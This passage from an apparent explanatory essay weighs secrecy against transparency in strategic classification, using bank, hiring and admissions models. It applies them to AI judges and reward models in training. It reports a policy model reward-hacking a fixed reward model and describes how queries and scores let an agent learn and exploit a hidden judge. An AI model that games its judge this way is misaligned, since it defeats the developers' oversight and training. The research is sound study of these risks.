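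This example depends on a regression without a constant term. A constant term would let the decision-maker subtract a shift that everyone makes and lose nothing. But Zrnic and colleagues found a similar pattern in logistic regression, a standard classification method, in a setting where only unqualified agents shift their features. They proved that neither side does worse when agents move first. In simulations, both sides did better in some settings, and the order made no difference in others.

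The result holds only if one side updates much faster than the other and the agents learn to account for the decision-maker's reaction. The agents in the university example look only at past rules, so they would never hold back in anticipation of a revision. The decision-maker does better against them by changing the rule slowly and letting them catch up.

### A judge that changes during training

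Neither paper studies AI judges, so applying them to a judge that a developer revises during training is inference. A policy's weights retain habits that earlier versions of the judge rewarded, so after a revision it will probably keep producing responses suited to the old version until new scores change it. But the judge is right to give such a response a low score, because the score corrects the policy. The delay uses up training steps, whereas the university's delay led it to refuse qualified people. The loss from not knowing where agents started should also be small, because the developer has the original model and can see how it responds.

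The work on update speed suggests that a policy has time to exploit all of a judge's flaws if the judge stays unchanged, and less time if the judge is revised often. But the policy wouldn't necessarily hold back as the agents in the regression example do, because ordinary training rewards a response for its current score, not for how a later version of the judge would treat it.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried revising the rules frequently. They trained a Qwen model for 200 steps against a reward model, a scoring model fitted to human preferences. Every five steps, another language model read 32 recent responses, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and proposed at most one new penalty. The Qwen model encountered these penalties only through its score.

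On counselling conversations, training against the fixed reward model alone kept raising that model's score, but results on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last 50 steps. With the changing penalties, the benchmark results peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84. In creative writing, the average late in training was 56.0 with the fixed reward model and 60.8 with the penalties.

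The penalties also took effect with some delay. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and it rose in the same way with penalties until one covered that habit. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until training ended.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision speed, because the penalties also added information that the reward model lacked. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, though quality under the fixed reward model also declined in a second grader's scores.

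One revision did not fix the reward model. Baldo and colleagues retrained it with about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the habits they had found, then trained a policy against the new version. Benchmark results again rose and then fell, and most of the habits the policy exploited were new.

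## The case for hiding all or part of the rule

The bank in the earlier examples can safely publish its threshold, because a threshold of 80 classifies everyone correctly once they have responded to it. Many decision-makers have no such rule. Whatever they publish, some unqualified people can easily satisfy it, or people put their effort into the wrong things. The arguments for secrecy concern these cases, and they rest on different assumptions about how agents behave when they don't know the rule.

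### A price for transparency

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, compare a designer's costs with a transparent algorithm and with a hidden one. One of their examples is a committee that judges job candidates by their professors' letters. Each candidate has a true quality X. The committee wants its grade to be close to X, but the professor wants it to be close to X + Θ, where Θ is her bias in the student's favour. The committee's cost is the average squared difference between its grade and X. The price of transparency is then a ratio:

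price of transparency = cost when the algorithm is transparent / cost when it is hidden

Under transparency, each side knows the other's strategy. The professor adds only part of her bias, because a more distorted letter carries less weight with the committee. Suppose quality and bias are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and bias has twice the variance of quality. By the paper's formulas, the professor adds half of her bias, and the committee estimates quality as two thirds of what she reports. If the committee sorts candidates into eight grades, its mean squared error is about 10 times what it would be with honest letters. The ratio rises to about 36 with sixteen grades, because finer grades make an honest system more precise but can't remove the professors' distortion.

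These ratios are large because Akyol and colleagues assume that people who don't know the algorithm report the truth. With a given number of grades, no designer can do better than when reports are truthful, so the ratio can never fall below 1, and transparency can never help. The ratio is best read as the most that secrecy could save, because people can distort their reports without knowing the rule. A professor, for example, can know that praise helps without knowing how a committee reads letters. The agents in Ghalme and colleagues' model also change their features without knowing the rule. A field experiment in Kenya has since compared how real people respond to hidden and published rules.

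### Why uncertainty can spread effort

Secrecy can also influence agents who know that something is hidden from them and respond as well as they can. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates who don't know which part of the syllabus an exam will cover have to learn all of it. Bevan and Hood used the same comparison with exams in 2004, after English health organisations had gamed a published list of performance indicators, and called for more randomness in assessment. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) shows when this reasoning holds.

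In their model, an employer wants an agent to work on two tasks. The agent finds one task cheaper than the other, but the employer doesn't know which. If the agent puts effort a into the cheap task and b into the dear one, the cost is

½(a + λb)²

where λ is the number of times dearer the second task is. The employer's benefit is

(δ × smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1)

so a δ of 3 means that the neglected task counts three times as much as the other. The employer can't observe effort. It sees only a measure of performance on each task, which is effort plus random noise.

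The agent's pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. If the employer publishes the same rate for both tasks, the agent does only the easier one. To make an agent willing to do both, the employer has to pay λ times as much for the task that agent finds harder. Offering two contracts and letting agents choose doesn't solve the problem, because the contract that pays extra for task 2 most attracts agents who find task 2 easier, and they will choose it and do only task 2. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts of this kind can get both types of agent to work on both tasks, however small the difference in difficulty.

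They propose instead that the employer announce two pay formulas, one favouring each task, and toss a coin to choose between them. The agent has to work without knowing which one will apply. The example below uses the paper's equations with invented numbers, counting effort and money in thousandths of the model's units. The harder task is 1.25 times as burdensome for the agent as the easier one. The employer pays 0.9 for each unit of performance on the task that the coin picks and nothing for the other. The agent dislikes risk enough to pay about 20 to avoid a fair bet of 100.

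| | All effort on the cheap task | Effort on both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the cheap and dear tasks | 400 and 0 | 212 and 150 |
| Cost of that effort | 80 | 80 |
| Expected pay if the coin picks the cheap task | 360 | 191 |
| Expected pay if it picks the dear task | 0 | 135 |
| Average pay | 180 | 163 |
| What that pay is worth to the agent, given the risk from the coin | 120 | 162 |

The right-hand column is the agent's best choice. It lowers average pay by 17, but the agent no longer faces a gamble between 360 and nothing. An agent who didn't mind risk would consider only average pay, and so would do only the easier task.

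To make the job worth taking, the employer must compensate the agent for risk as well as effort. Suppose δ is 3 and the measures are fairly noisy, with a variance of 0.02 in the model's original units. The next table compares the coin toss with a published contract that pays 0.4 for each unit of performance on either task. Both lead to the same total cost of effort.

| | Published equal rates | Coin toss |
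|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the employer | 100 | 166 |
| Compensation for effort | 80 | 80 |
| Compensation for noisy measures | 13 | 32 |
| Compensation for the coin toss | 0 | 2 |
| What the employer keeps | 7 | 52 |

The coin toss adds little risk to the agent's pay, because the agent has already hedged against it. More of the risk comes from tying pay at a high rate to a single noisy measure, when two measures would have averaged out some of the noise.

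The best published menu leaves the employer better off than equal rates do. It gets one type of agent to divide effort equally and lets the other specialise, which leaves the employer with 41. The coin toss leaves the employer with more than that, but well short of the 82 it could keep if it knew which task each agent found easier.

### When the coin toss wins

The result depends heavily on how strongly agents prefer one task. If the task they like less costs them twice as much as the other and everything else stays the same, the employer is left with less than 10 under any coin toss that gets the agent to work on both tasks, compared with 29 under published contracts that let every agent specialise.

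Ederer and colleagues prove that a published contract is also better than the coin toss when the employer knows which task the agent finds easier, since it can then pay more for the other. The same is true when the agent minds risk too little to work on both tasks, or when the employer's desire for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference between the tasks (δ ≤ λ).

They prove that the coin toss beats every published menu in three extreme cases, as long as the employer values balance enough:

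- The agent has only a very slight preference between the tasks. Published contracts still can't get balanced effort from both types of agent, but even a little risk is enough to produce it.
- The agent is extremely averse to risk and the measures are almost exact.
- The noise is negligible, or it affects both measures in the same way. Averaging the two measures then wouldn't reduce the risk, so there is little lost by rewarding them unequally.

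In each case, the employer does almost as well as if it knew which task each agent found easy. The researchers' numerical results follow the same pattern in less extreme cases.

"Every published menu" here means every menu of linear contracts, in which pay rises at a constant rate with each measure. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that, for any coin toss, some nonlinear published contract would create the same incentives at a lower cost because it would spare the agent the gamble. They object that such contracts would be complicated to describe and hard to understand. That is a good reason to avoid them when paying people, but a weaker one when software does both the scoring and the responding. Some nonlinear rules are also simple enough for people to understand. For example, an employer could openly encourage balance by rewarding only the weaker of the two performances.

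The argument also needs an agent who dislikes risk, and whether that describes a policy in training is a separate question.

### Telling agents part of the truth

A decision-maker can also tell agents something true but incomplete. In Cohen and colleagues' model, agents start with shared beliefs about which rule applies. The decision-maker names a set of rules that must include the real one. Agents then rule out every rule outside the set and keep the relative odds of those inside it. A technology company does something similar when it tells applicants that an interview will cover lists and binary trees, and so does a lender that says it ignores collateral.

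Each agent then makes the move that maximises the chance of acceptance minus the cost, with acceptance worth 1. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two kinds of agent. Two thirds of the population are qualified, and the rest are not. An unqualified agent can imitate the features of a qualified one at a cost of 0.75, while imitation in the other direction costs 2. Agents think three rules are equally likely:

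- Rule A accepts anyone with the features of a qualified agent.
- Rule B accepts anyone with the features of an unqualified agent.
- Rule C accepts nobody.

The real rule is A. Qualified agents never move, because the burden of moving outweighs the benefit of acceptance. The unqualified agent's decision depends on what the decision-maker says.

| What the decision-maker says | Unqualified agent's payoff from staying | Payoff from imitating | Accuracy |
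|---|---|---|---|
| "The rule is A" | 0 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 2/3 |
| "The rule is A or B" | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 − 0.75 = −0.42 | 1 |

If the decision-maker publishes rule A, unqualified agents imitate qualified ones and pass. Publishing and using B or C would be even less accurate. If the decision-maker uses A but agents think B is equally likely, imitation is no longer worthwhile, so unqualified agents don't attempt it and A correctly rejects them.

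The example is a good argument against full disclosure but a poor one for partial disclosure, since disclosing nothing works just as well. The same is true of the paper's other introductory example, in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and only people who start at 1.9 or above are qualified. Agents can raise their scores at a cost of 1 per unit. The best published threshold is 2, but everyone who starts above 1 can reach it, so the decision-maker gets 45% of cases wrong. Suppose instead that the threshold is still 2 but unpublished, and agents believe it is 1.8 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Going from 1.8 to 2 would cost 0.2 and add only 0.1 to the chance of acceptance, so agents who raise their scores to 1.8 stop there and are rejected. Only those who start above 1.9 go on to 2. The decision-maker then classifies everyone correctly, provided it doesn't correct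 the agents' belief, which puts 90% probability on the wrong threshold.

The bank example shows how partial disclosure might beat both full disclosure and full secrecy. Suppose the bank can't move its threshold from 70, and applicants think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90. As before, only applicants who start above 60 will repay, and nobody will climb 20 points or more.

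- If the bank publishes the threshold, everyone who starts above 50 gets a loan, including 100 people who will default.
- If it says nothing, applicants are too unsure for climbing to be worthwhile. Nobody moves, and the bank refuses the 100 qualified people who start between 60 and 70.
- If it says that the threshold is between 65 and 80, applicants who want a loan aim for 80 to be certain of passing. That is worthwhile only for those who start above 60, so the bank makes no mistakes.

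This follows the solution that Cohen and colleagues derive for uniform beliefs. The decision-maker announces a range narrow enough for people to respond to it, and sets the top of the range so that, as nearly as possible, only qualified people find it worthwhile to reach it. If agents' initial beliefs span a wide range, the decision-maker should also check whether saying nothing would be more accurate. A bank that could change its threshold could simply publish 80. Partial disclosure is therefore most useful when the decision-maker cannot change its rule, or when no published rule can separate qualified from unqualified people.

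Deciding what to disclose is much harder when agents' beliefs can take any form. Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. It is hard because each extra rule in the disclosed set makes the real one seem less likely. In their proof, the decision-maker gets every case right only if agents end up assigning the real rule a probability of exactly 2/3. Agents start by assigning it 1/2, with the other rules sharing the rest. The decision-maker therefore has to include other rules with a combined probability of exactly 1/4. That amounts to choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to half the total, which is a well-known hard problem. If agents think all the rules are equally likely, an algorithm can find the best set in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of rules. For 100 rules, that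 is on the order of a million steps.

Agents can have just as much trouble working out how to respond. Cohen and colleagues show that the number of steps needed to find the best response can grow exponentially with the number of possible rules, although the problem is manageable for linear rules with few features. Real applicants given a long list of possible rules may therefore not respond as the decision-maker planned. Ghalme and colleagues found the same danger in hiding a rule altogether.

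### A secret rule and a published lottery

Ederer and colleagues call their coin toss opaque, but the agent knows both pay formulas and the odds, and only the result is hidden. This differs from keeping a fixed rule secret because applicants can learn about a fixed threshold from their friends' results, while nobody can predict a coin toss by studying earlier ones. An agent who knows the odds also has no mistaken beliefs about the rule, so the decision-maker can work out how the agent will respond.

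Some of the advantages remain even if the employer doesn't publish the odds. If the employer chooses the formula while the agent is working, the only equilibrium is the same as with a fair coin. An agent who expected one task to be favoured would put more work into it, and the employer would then prefer to reward the other. If the employer waits until it has seen the agent's performance, it has an incentive to choose the formula that pays less. An agent who foresees this divides effort between the tasks even more evenly, and the employer does at least as well as with the coin.

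*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) applies the idea of a published lottery to classification. The decision-maker publishes a set of classifiers and the probability of using each, then makes a separate draw for every agent. Braverman and Garg had shown in 2020 that randomness could help, but Geary and Gouk report that the 2020 examples were limited to linear classifiers with one feature.

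Suppose a bank can check either an applicant's savings or their employment history, but not both. Qualified people have good records on both, and unqualified people on neither. An unqualified applicant can fake either record at a cost of 1.5, and a loan is worth 2. If the bank announces that it always checks savings, every unqualified applicant fakes savings and gets a loan. If it instead announces that it will toss a coin for each applicant to decide which record to check, faking one record gives an even chance of a loan, which is worth 1 on average, and faking both costs 3. No unqualified applicant then fakes anything, and the bank makes no mistakes. The example depends on the limit on checks, because a bank that could check both records would require both.

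The best lottery can never be less accurate than the best single rule, because a lottery can give one rule a probability of 1. Geary and Gouk also claim that the best lottery is strictly more accurate if even the best single rule makes some mistakes and there are at least two equally accurate rules that agents can't game with the same response. They expect this to happen when several features carry much the same information.

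However, their proof assumes that the agents' best response to a rule is also the response that causes that rule the most errors. This is true when only unqualified people change their features, as in the example, but false when the decision-maker relies on qualified people to change theirs, as the bank with a threshold of 80 does. Suppose that qualified applicants start with neither record and have to build whichever one the bank checks, at a cost of 1.5. A coin toss would discourage them too, and the bank would refuse them all. Geary and Gouk's two conditions can still hold in this case, for instance if a few unqualified people already have both records. A lottery therefore helps when it mainly discourages gaming, but can backfire when qualified people also have to make an effort to pass.

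Lotteries have other drawbacks. Two identical applicants may get different results, and Geary and Gouk note that existing regulations may limit the use of random classifiers. Ahmadi and colleagues found that a decision-maker still learning which rule to use can make far more mistakes if it hides the draw.

### Whose interests secrecy serves

In all these models, the decision-maker wants what it says it wants. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) question that assumption in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They argue that lenders, employers and public bodies act on the public's behalf to varying degrees, and that secrecy allows them to put their own interests first. A decision-maker that warns about gaming may be hiding bias or poor work. New York City school officials, for example, justify secrecy about their admissions lottery partly by saying that parents would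 game it. Cofone and Strandburg don't think such claims should be accepted at face value.

They also think that gaming is a smaller threat than decision-makers suggest. In their view, disclosing something about a system can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The criterion is an imperfect enough stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
- People can change the features that the disclosure concerns.
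- The change is worth its cost to them.
- The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

The bank's threshold meets all four conditions, because applicants can easily raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. But a bank could disclose many things that don't meet them. Applicants can't change their age or control the data the bank used to train its classifier. When a system combines many variables in a complicated way, even people who know a lot about it may not be able to tell which changes would help.

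In Ederer and colleagues' model, the employer has to compensate the agent for the risk created by the coin toss, since the agent could otherwise turn down the job. The employer therefore uses the coin toss only when the benefits outweigh that cost. A bank that hides its rule doesn't compensate applicants for the money they waste on unnecessary changes, so it may choose secrecy even when secrecy costs applicants more in total than the bank gains.

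Cofone and Strandburg's objection still leaves room for some secrecy. They accept that opacity can inhibit gaming, and that gaming wastes people's time and effort. It also makes an algorithm less informative, so the decision-maker either makes worse decisions or has to do more screening. They propose disclosing different things to different audiences. A decision-maker could show the parts of a system that are open to gaming to an auditor but not to applicants. It could also publish its error rates for different groups, which wouldn't help anyone game the system. Large disparities would create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the decision-maker would have to rebut.

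The same separation is possible with an AI judge. A developer may fear that the policy will game the rubric, but outside reviewers can read the rubric without it entering the policy's prompt, so this fear is no reason to hide it from them. Publishing the rubric is riskier because it could end up in a later policy's pretraining data.

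## The case that secrecy does not last: what queries reveal

The arguments for hiding a fixed rule depend on agents not knowing it. Hardt and colleagues doubted that agents would stay ignorant, since outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its outcomes. How fast they learn depends largely on whether they can choose the cases whose outcomes they see.

### Ten questions or two thousand examples

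Suppose a classifier accepts every number above a threshold between 0 and 1. An agent who sees its verdicts on m random numbers learns only that the threshold lies between the highest rejected number and the lowest accepted one. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range from 0 to 1, the gap between the two numbers averages 2/(m + 2). The average gap is about 0.17 after ten verdicts, and narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 verdicts.

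An agent who can choose which numbers to test needs only ten verdicts to narrow the range where a hidden threshold could lie to 1/1,024 of its original size. It tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time, so each verdict halves the range. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples hides its threshold of 80 but answers trial applications. It refuses applications at 50 and 75, accepts them at 87.5 and 81.25, and refuses one at 78.125. The applicant now knows the threshold to within about three points, and five more trials narrow that to about a tenth of a point.

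The applicant also knows that the score at the top of the gap passes. Unlike the agents in Ghalme and colleagues' work, who often stopped just short of the boundary, someone who has searched can aim for that score, which exceeds the boundary by no more than the width of the gap.

Rules with many features are harder to learn this way, especially for agents who can only pick from existing cases. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, studied rules that compare a weighted sum of d normally distributed features with a threshold. If the rule accepts only a small share p of cases, an agent limited to existing cases needs roughly d/p verdicts to learn it well, and choosing which cases to ask about barely helps unless there are extremely many to choose from. An agent who can make up its own cases needs roughly 1/p + d verdicts. With 100 features and 1% of cases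 accepted, that is 10,000 verdicts against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The 1/p is the number of tries it takes to find a first accepted case. When cases have many dimensions, finding one accepted case barely helps an agent find another in an existing pool, so the agent has to repeat the search each time. An agent who can make up cases has to search only once, and hardly has to search at all if someone supplies a few accepted examples. A loan applicant could get these from approved friends who share their records.

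### How much one answer reveals

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which is enough to halve the possibilities. A numerical score can carry much more. If a score is an exact weighted sum of 20 features, an agent can work out every weight from 21 scores, one for an original case and one for each of 20 variants that change a single feature. With only yes-or-no answers, the agent would need a separate search for each weight.

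The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues fall in between. The four-item rubric described earlier, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, allows 16 combinations of satisfied items but only 14 different totals. Someone who knew the weights could usually tell from the score which items a response had satisfied. The response that scored 1.9 out of 2.9 is an exception, because it would have received the same total if it had met the important and optional items instead of the essential one. A score from this rubric carries at most 3.8 bits of information, and a single rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3. Neither reveals the criteria, so the agent has to infer them from how the score changes when it changes its response.

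A comparison also carries one bit, and comparisons alone can't locate a threshold. But *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) found that they can be valuable when combined with verdicts. Suppose a rule adds up the weights of 20 yes-or-no features and applies a threshold. There are about a million possible cases, and an agent that gets only verdicts may have to ask about all of them to be certain of every answer. If it can also ask which of two cases scores higher, it needs on the order of 20², or 400, questions, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Comparisons don't always help this much. Kane and colleagues constructed sets of points with three or more features where an agent still has to ask about a fixed share of them, however many there are.

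Wrong answers slow the search down. If each answer is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, an agent needs about

log₂ n / (1 − H(q)), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

questions to find one of n positions. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) explains the denominator as the information that gets through per answer. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no method can do substantially better when n is large. For 1,024 positions, the formula gives:

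| Share of wrong answers | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 40% | 344 |

An agent who wants to be nearly certain needs some more queries. Even so, a decision-maker that gives false answers 40% of the time only delays a patient agent, and makes many bad decisions in the meantime.

Noise gives this protection only if the errors vary from one query to the next. An AI judge has this kind of noise if it gives the same response a 6 on one reading and an 8 on another. Consistently overrating long answers gives no such protection, because a policy can learn that bias as easily as anything else about the judge.

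All these counts assume an agent who asks good questions. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), language-model agents searched for good candidates using noisy measurements, and they used 75% to 96% of them to retest candidates. Two simple scripted strategies used a quarter of theirs this way. The agents were good at picking the best candidate they had tested, but they tested so few different candidates that they did worse than a script.

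### Finding a pass without learning the rule

A spammer needs only one message that gets through the filter and still sells the product, not knowledge of how the filter works. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries it takes to find such an input when the filter is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. They treated an input as worse for the adversary the further it is from the one the adversary would ideally send.

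They proved that the number of queries is polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the starting examples. It therefore grows much more slowly as features are added than it would if the adversary tried every combination. If the features are continuous, the adversary can get as close as it likes to the lowest possible cost. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word appears, and all cost the same to change, it can find an accepted input that costs at most twice the minimum.

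The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The adversary can submit any input and always learns whether the classifier accepts it.
- It knows which features the classifier uses and what it costs to change each one.
- It starts with one accepted input and one rejected input.
- The classifier stays the same and doesn't make random errors. Lowd and Meek left noisy and frequently retrained classifiers as open questions.

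With yes-or-no features, it can be computationally infeasible even to determine whether a given feature ever affects the verdict. The adversary can still find a way to pass with only small changes to its input, so passing can be much easier than learning the rule. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, 2010) extended this result to a broader family of classifiers, again without requiring the adversary to reconstruct the boundary.

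Lowd and Meek also counted queries in simulations against two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common words, the adversary typically needed about 10,000 queries for one filter and 25,000 for the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, it typically needed 119,000 and 261,000, and the worst run took about 6.5 million. At least half of the disguised messages changed no more than 17% more words than the minimum, and none changed more than 50% more. These figures exclude runs in which the adversary never found a first word that made a difference, which made up 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

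One training pass by Gunjal and colleagues would produce about 320,000 scored responses, more than any of these typical query counts, and each score carries more information than a spam filter's label. The comparison is loose, because an AI judge isn't a linear classifier and a policy doesn't choose its responses to investigate the judge. Lowd and Meek also designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they note that an adversary who knows the domain could use far fewer queries.

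Some rules stay hidden even when people can query them. If a classifier accepts only two inputs out of an enormous number, someone who knows one of them can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying every input. A password works like this, because a near miss gets the same refusal as a wild guess. Queries reveal more about a rubric that gives partial credit, because the score rises with each item the policy satisfies.

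### Agents who can try again

An agent that can retry and keep its best result can make a small change, apply, and repeat until it passes, so it doesn't need to estimate the rule.

This matters a lot for the bank that can't move its threshold from 70. Only applicants who start above 60 will repay, and all applicants think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90. With one application each, nobody climbs. But suppose applications are free and unlimited. Someone who starts at 55 applies, is refused, gains a point and applies again. She expects to need 17.5 points, which would cost 1.75 units, and a loan is worth 2, so she keeps climbing. The same reasoning applies to everyone who starts above 50, and they all stop at 70 with a loan.

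| What the bank says | Mistakes with one application each | Mistakes with unlimited applications |
|---|---|---|
| "The threshold is 70" | 100 unqualified people accepted | 100 unqualified people accepted |
| Nothing | 100 qualified people refused | 100 unqualified people accepted |
| "It is between 65 and 80" | None | 75 unqualified people accepted |

With unlimited applications, hiding the threshold has the same result as publishing it. The 100 qualified people whom secrecy had excluded now get loans, but so do 100 people who will default. The partial disclosure that worked perfectly before also fails, because applicants no longer have to aim for 80 to be safe. Everyone who starts above 52.5 finds it worthwhile to climb until they pass.

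Retrying also removes most of the damage in the example based on Ghalme and colleagues' setting, where agents who believed that a threshold of 2 was 1.9 raised the error to 47.7%. If those agents can move a little further after a refusal, all the qualified ones pass. The error then falls to 4%, because the unqualified people who start between −0.1 and 0, who make up 4% of the population, also pass. They would not have tried to reach 2 from their starting point, but once they are at 1.9, the last 0.1 takes little extra effort.

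When results are noisy, retrying can help people who change nothing and learn nothing. *Best vs. All* (Kannan, Niu and colleagues, 2021) models a college admissions test that students can pass or fail by luck. If the test is right 80% of the time, a weak student has a 20% chance of passing once, a 36% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. A strong student's chance rises from 80% to 96% with a second attempt, which leaves little room for further improvement. If the college sees only the best score, its decisions therefore become less accurate, and students who can afford to retake the test gain an advantage. *Best vs. All* finds that when students have to report every score, the college relies on the first one, which removes the benefit of retaking.

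Retakes can also weaken the incentive to improve. American colleges often combine a student's best mathematics and verbal scores, even if they come from different test dates. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) shows that this inflates scores more than using the best single sitting. In the paper's main model, it also leads students to prepare less for the first sitting, because a second one can make up for bad luck in either subject.

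### Rationing the feedback

Defenders of secrecy can reply that nobody has to answer unlimited queries. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have had to consider such limits. Participants submit predictions for a test set whose answers the organiser hides, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Participants who keep adjusting their models to the leaderboard can fit the hidden answers instead of the underlying problem, so their scores improve even though their models would do no better on new data.

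The damage can be severe if the leaderboard reports every score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a participant can submit random guesses, keep those that happen to score better than chance, and combine them by majority vote. The combined submission scores well on the leaderboard but does no better than guessing on other data. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, limited how often people could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. With 4,000 hidden answers, Blum and Hardt's result applies to any rounding finer than about 0.016, so five decimal places is far too fine.

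They proposed a method called the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. Here is a short run with a margin of 0.01, where scores are error rates and lower is better:

| Submission | Actual error on the hidden answers | Error shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.284 | 0.28 |
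| 5 | 0.274 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.26 |

The second submission is slightly better than the first and the third is worse, but the participant sees 0.30 both times. Only the fourth falls below 0.29, so the Ladder reports a new score, rounded to the nearest 0.01.

Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard's error by the largest gap that ever opens between the best score it shows and the true error rate of the best submission so far. With n hidden answers and k submissions, and leaving out constants, they proved that:

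- Under full reporting, a participant can force an error of at least √(k/n).
- Under the Ladder with a suitable margin, the error is at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever participants do.

With 4,000 hidden answers, increasing the number of submissions from 10 to 1,000 makes the first expression ten times larger but the second only about 13% larger. The Ladder stays accurate because error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows only about 100 reported improvements, however many submissions there are.

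The guarantee improves slowly as the organiser adds data. Halving the bound takes about eight times as many hidden answers, but would take only four times as many if participants fixed all their submissions in advance. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added random noise to the comparisons and the reported scores, which improved the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). He also proved that no leaderboard can improve on the original rate if its released scores stay close to the measured ones.

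Rationing queries works only if the organiser knows who is submitting them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Loan applicants who compare results with friends get around a limit on applications in much the same way.

### What honest participants lose

The fifth submission in the table was a real improvement on the fourth, but its author gets the same response as someone who made their model worse. Coarse rounding has the same drawback. A limit on submissions gives people fewer chances to find ordinary mistakes, and if the organiser withholds scores until the competition ends, nobody can use them to improve.

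These losses may be small in a competition. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, and the rankings barely changed. When they compared the leader with the next nine submissions on separate data, only those in eighth and ninth place were clearly different from the leader, so the small differences that a Ladder would hide were mostly noise.

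A bank's customers have more to lose from a limit on retries. If the bank accepts only one application per person, the result is the first column of the earlier table, where keeping the threshold secret shuts out 100 qualified people. The limit protects the bank from unqualified applicants who would find the threshold by trial and error, but it also denies a second chance to qualified applicants who misjudged it.

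The Ladder also stops only one kind of gaming, in which participants exploit chance features of a finite set of answers. If the scoring criterion is wrong, for instance because it rewards length, longer submissions will beat the previous best by a clear margin and the Ladder will report each improvement.

### Why a training judge has to keep answering

A judge used for training can't restrict its scores like this. The algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used learns from the differences between the 16 scores for each prompt. Under the Ladder, nearly all 16 would be the same, so the algorithm would have no basis for favoring any response.

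Ratings used in training can also reveal far more information than a Ladder does. By Blum and Hardt's counting argument, a Ladder with a margin of 0.01 reveals at most about 2,700 bits over 320,000 submissions. The same number of ratings from 1 to 10 could carry about a million bits, and reducing each rating to a pass or fail would still leave up to 320,000. Delaying the scores wouldn't reduce the total, since the developer can pause training until they arrive. Ending training early would reduce it, but would prevent further improvement as well as further gaming.

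Training doesn't need a reference score, so the developer can ration it. With one reading every 20 steps, as in *Rubric Dropout*, a 200-step run would produce about ten. Even these can leak information about the reference judge if the developer uses them to decide when to stop or which of many runs to keep, because the chosen policy is then selected partly for fitting that judge's quirks. Hardt notes that stopping early based on results can be treated as a leaderboard problem. A developer who replaces the current best policy only when a new one beats it by a clear margin on the reference score is, in effect, using the Ladder.

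## When hiding helps and when it harms

In the earlier examples, a bank with a threshold of 80 can only lose by hiding it, while a bank stuck with a threshold of 70 can gain by hiding part of it. Researchers disagree about secrecy largely because they study different situations. These differ mainly in whether the decision-maker built the rule to withstand gaming, and whether people respond to it by gaming or by improving.

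### A threshold that makes no allowance for gaming

In the earlier example, each person has one normally distributed feature, those at 0 or above are qualified, and nobody will move by more than 2. The robust threshold is 2, and hiding it from people who guess slightly low raises the error from zero to 47.7%.

Suppose the decision-maker didn't consider gaming and set the threshold at 0 (the figures in this example are the writer's own arithmetic). If people know the threshold, everyone who starts above −2 passes, including unqualified people who make up 47.7% of the population. If people believe the threshold is −0.1, the unqualified people who try to pass stop at −0.1 and fail, while the qualified pass without moving. The error is then zero, so hiding this threshold helps exactly as much as hiding the robust one harmed. If people believe the threshold is 0.1, nearly all the same unqualified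 people move up to 0.1 and pass. The error is then 47.1%, so hiding the threshold reduces it by less than one percentage point.

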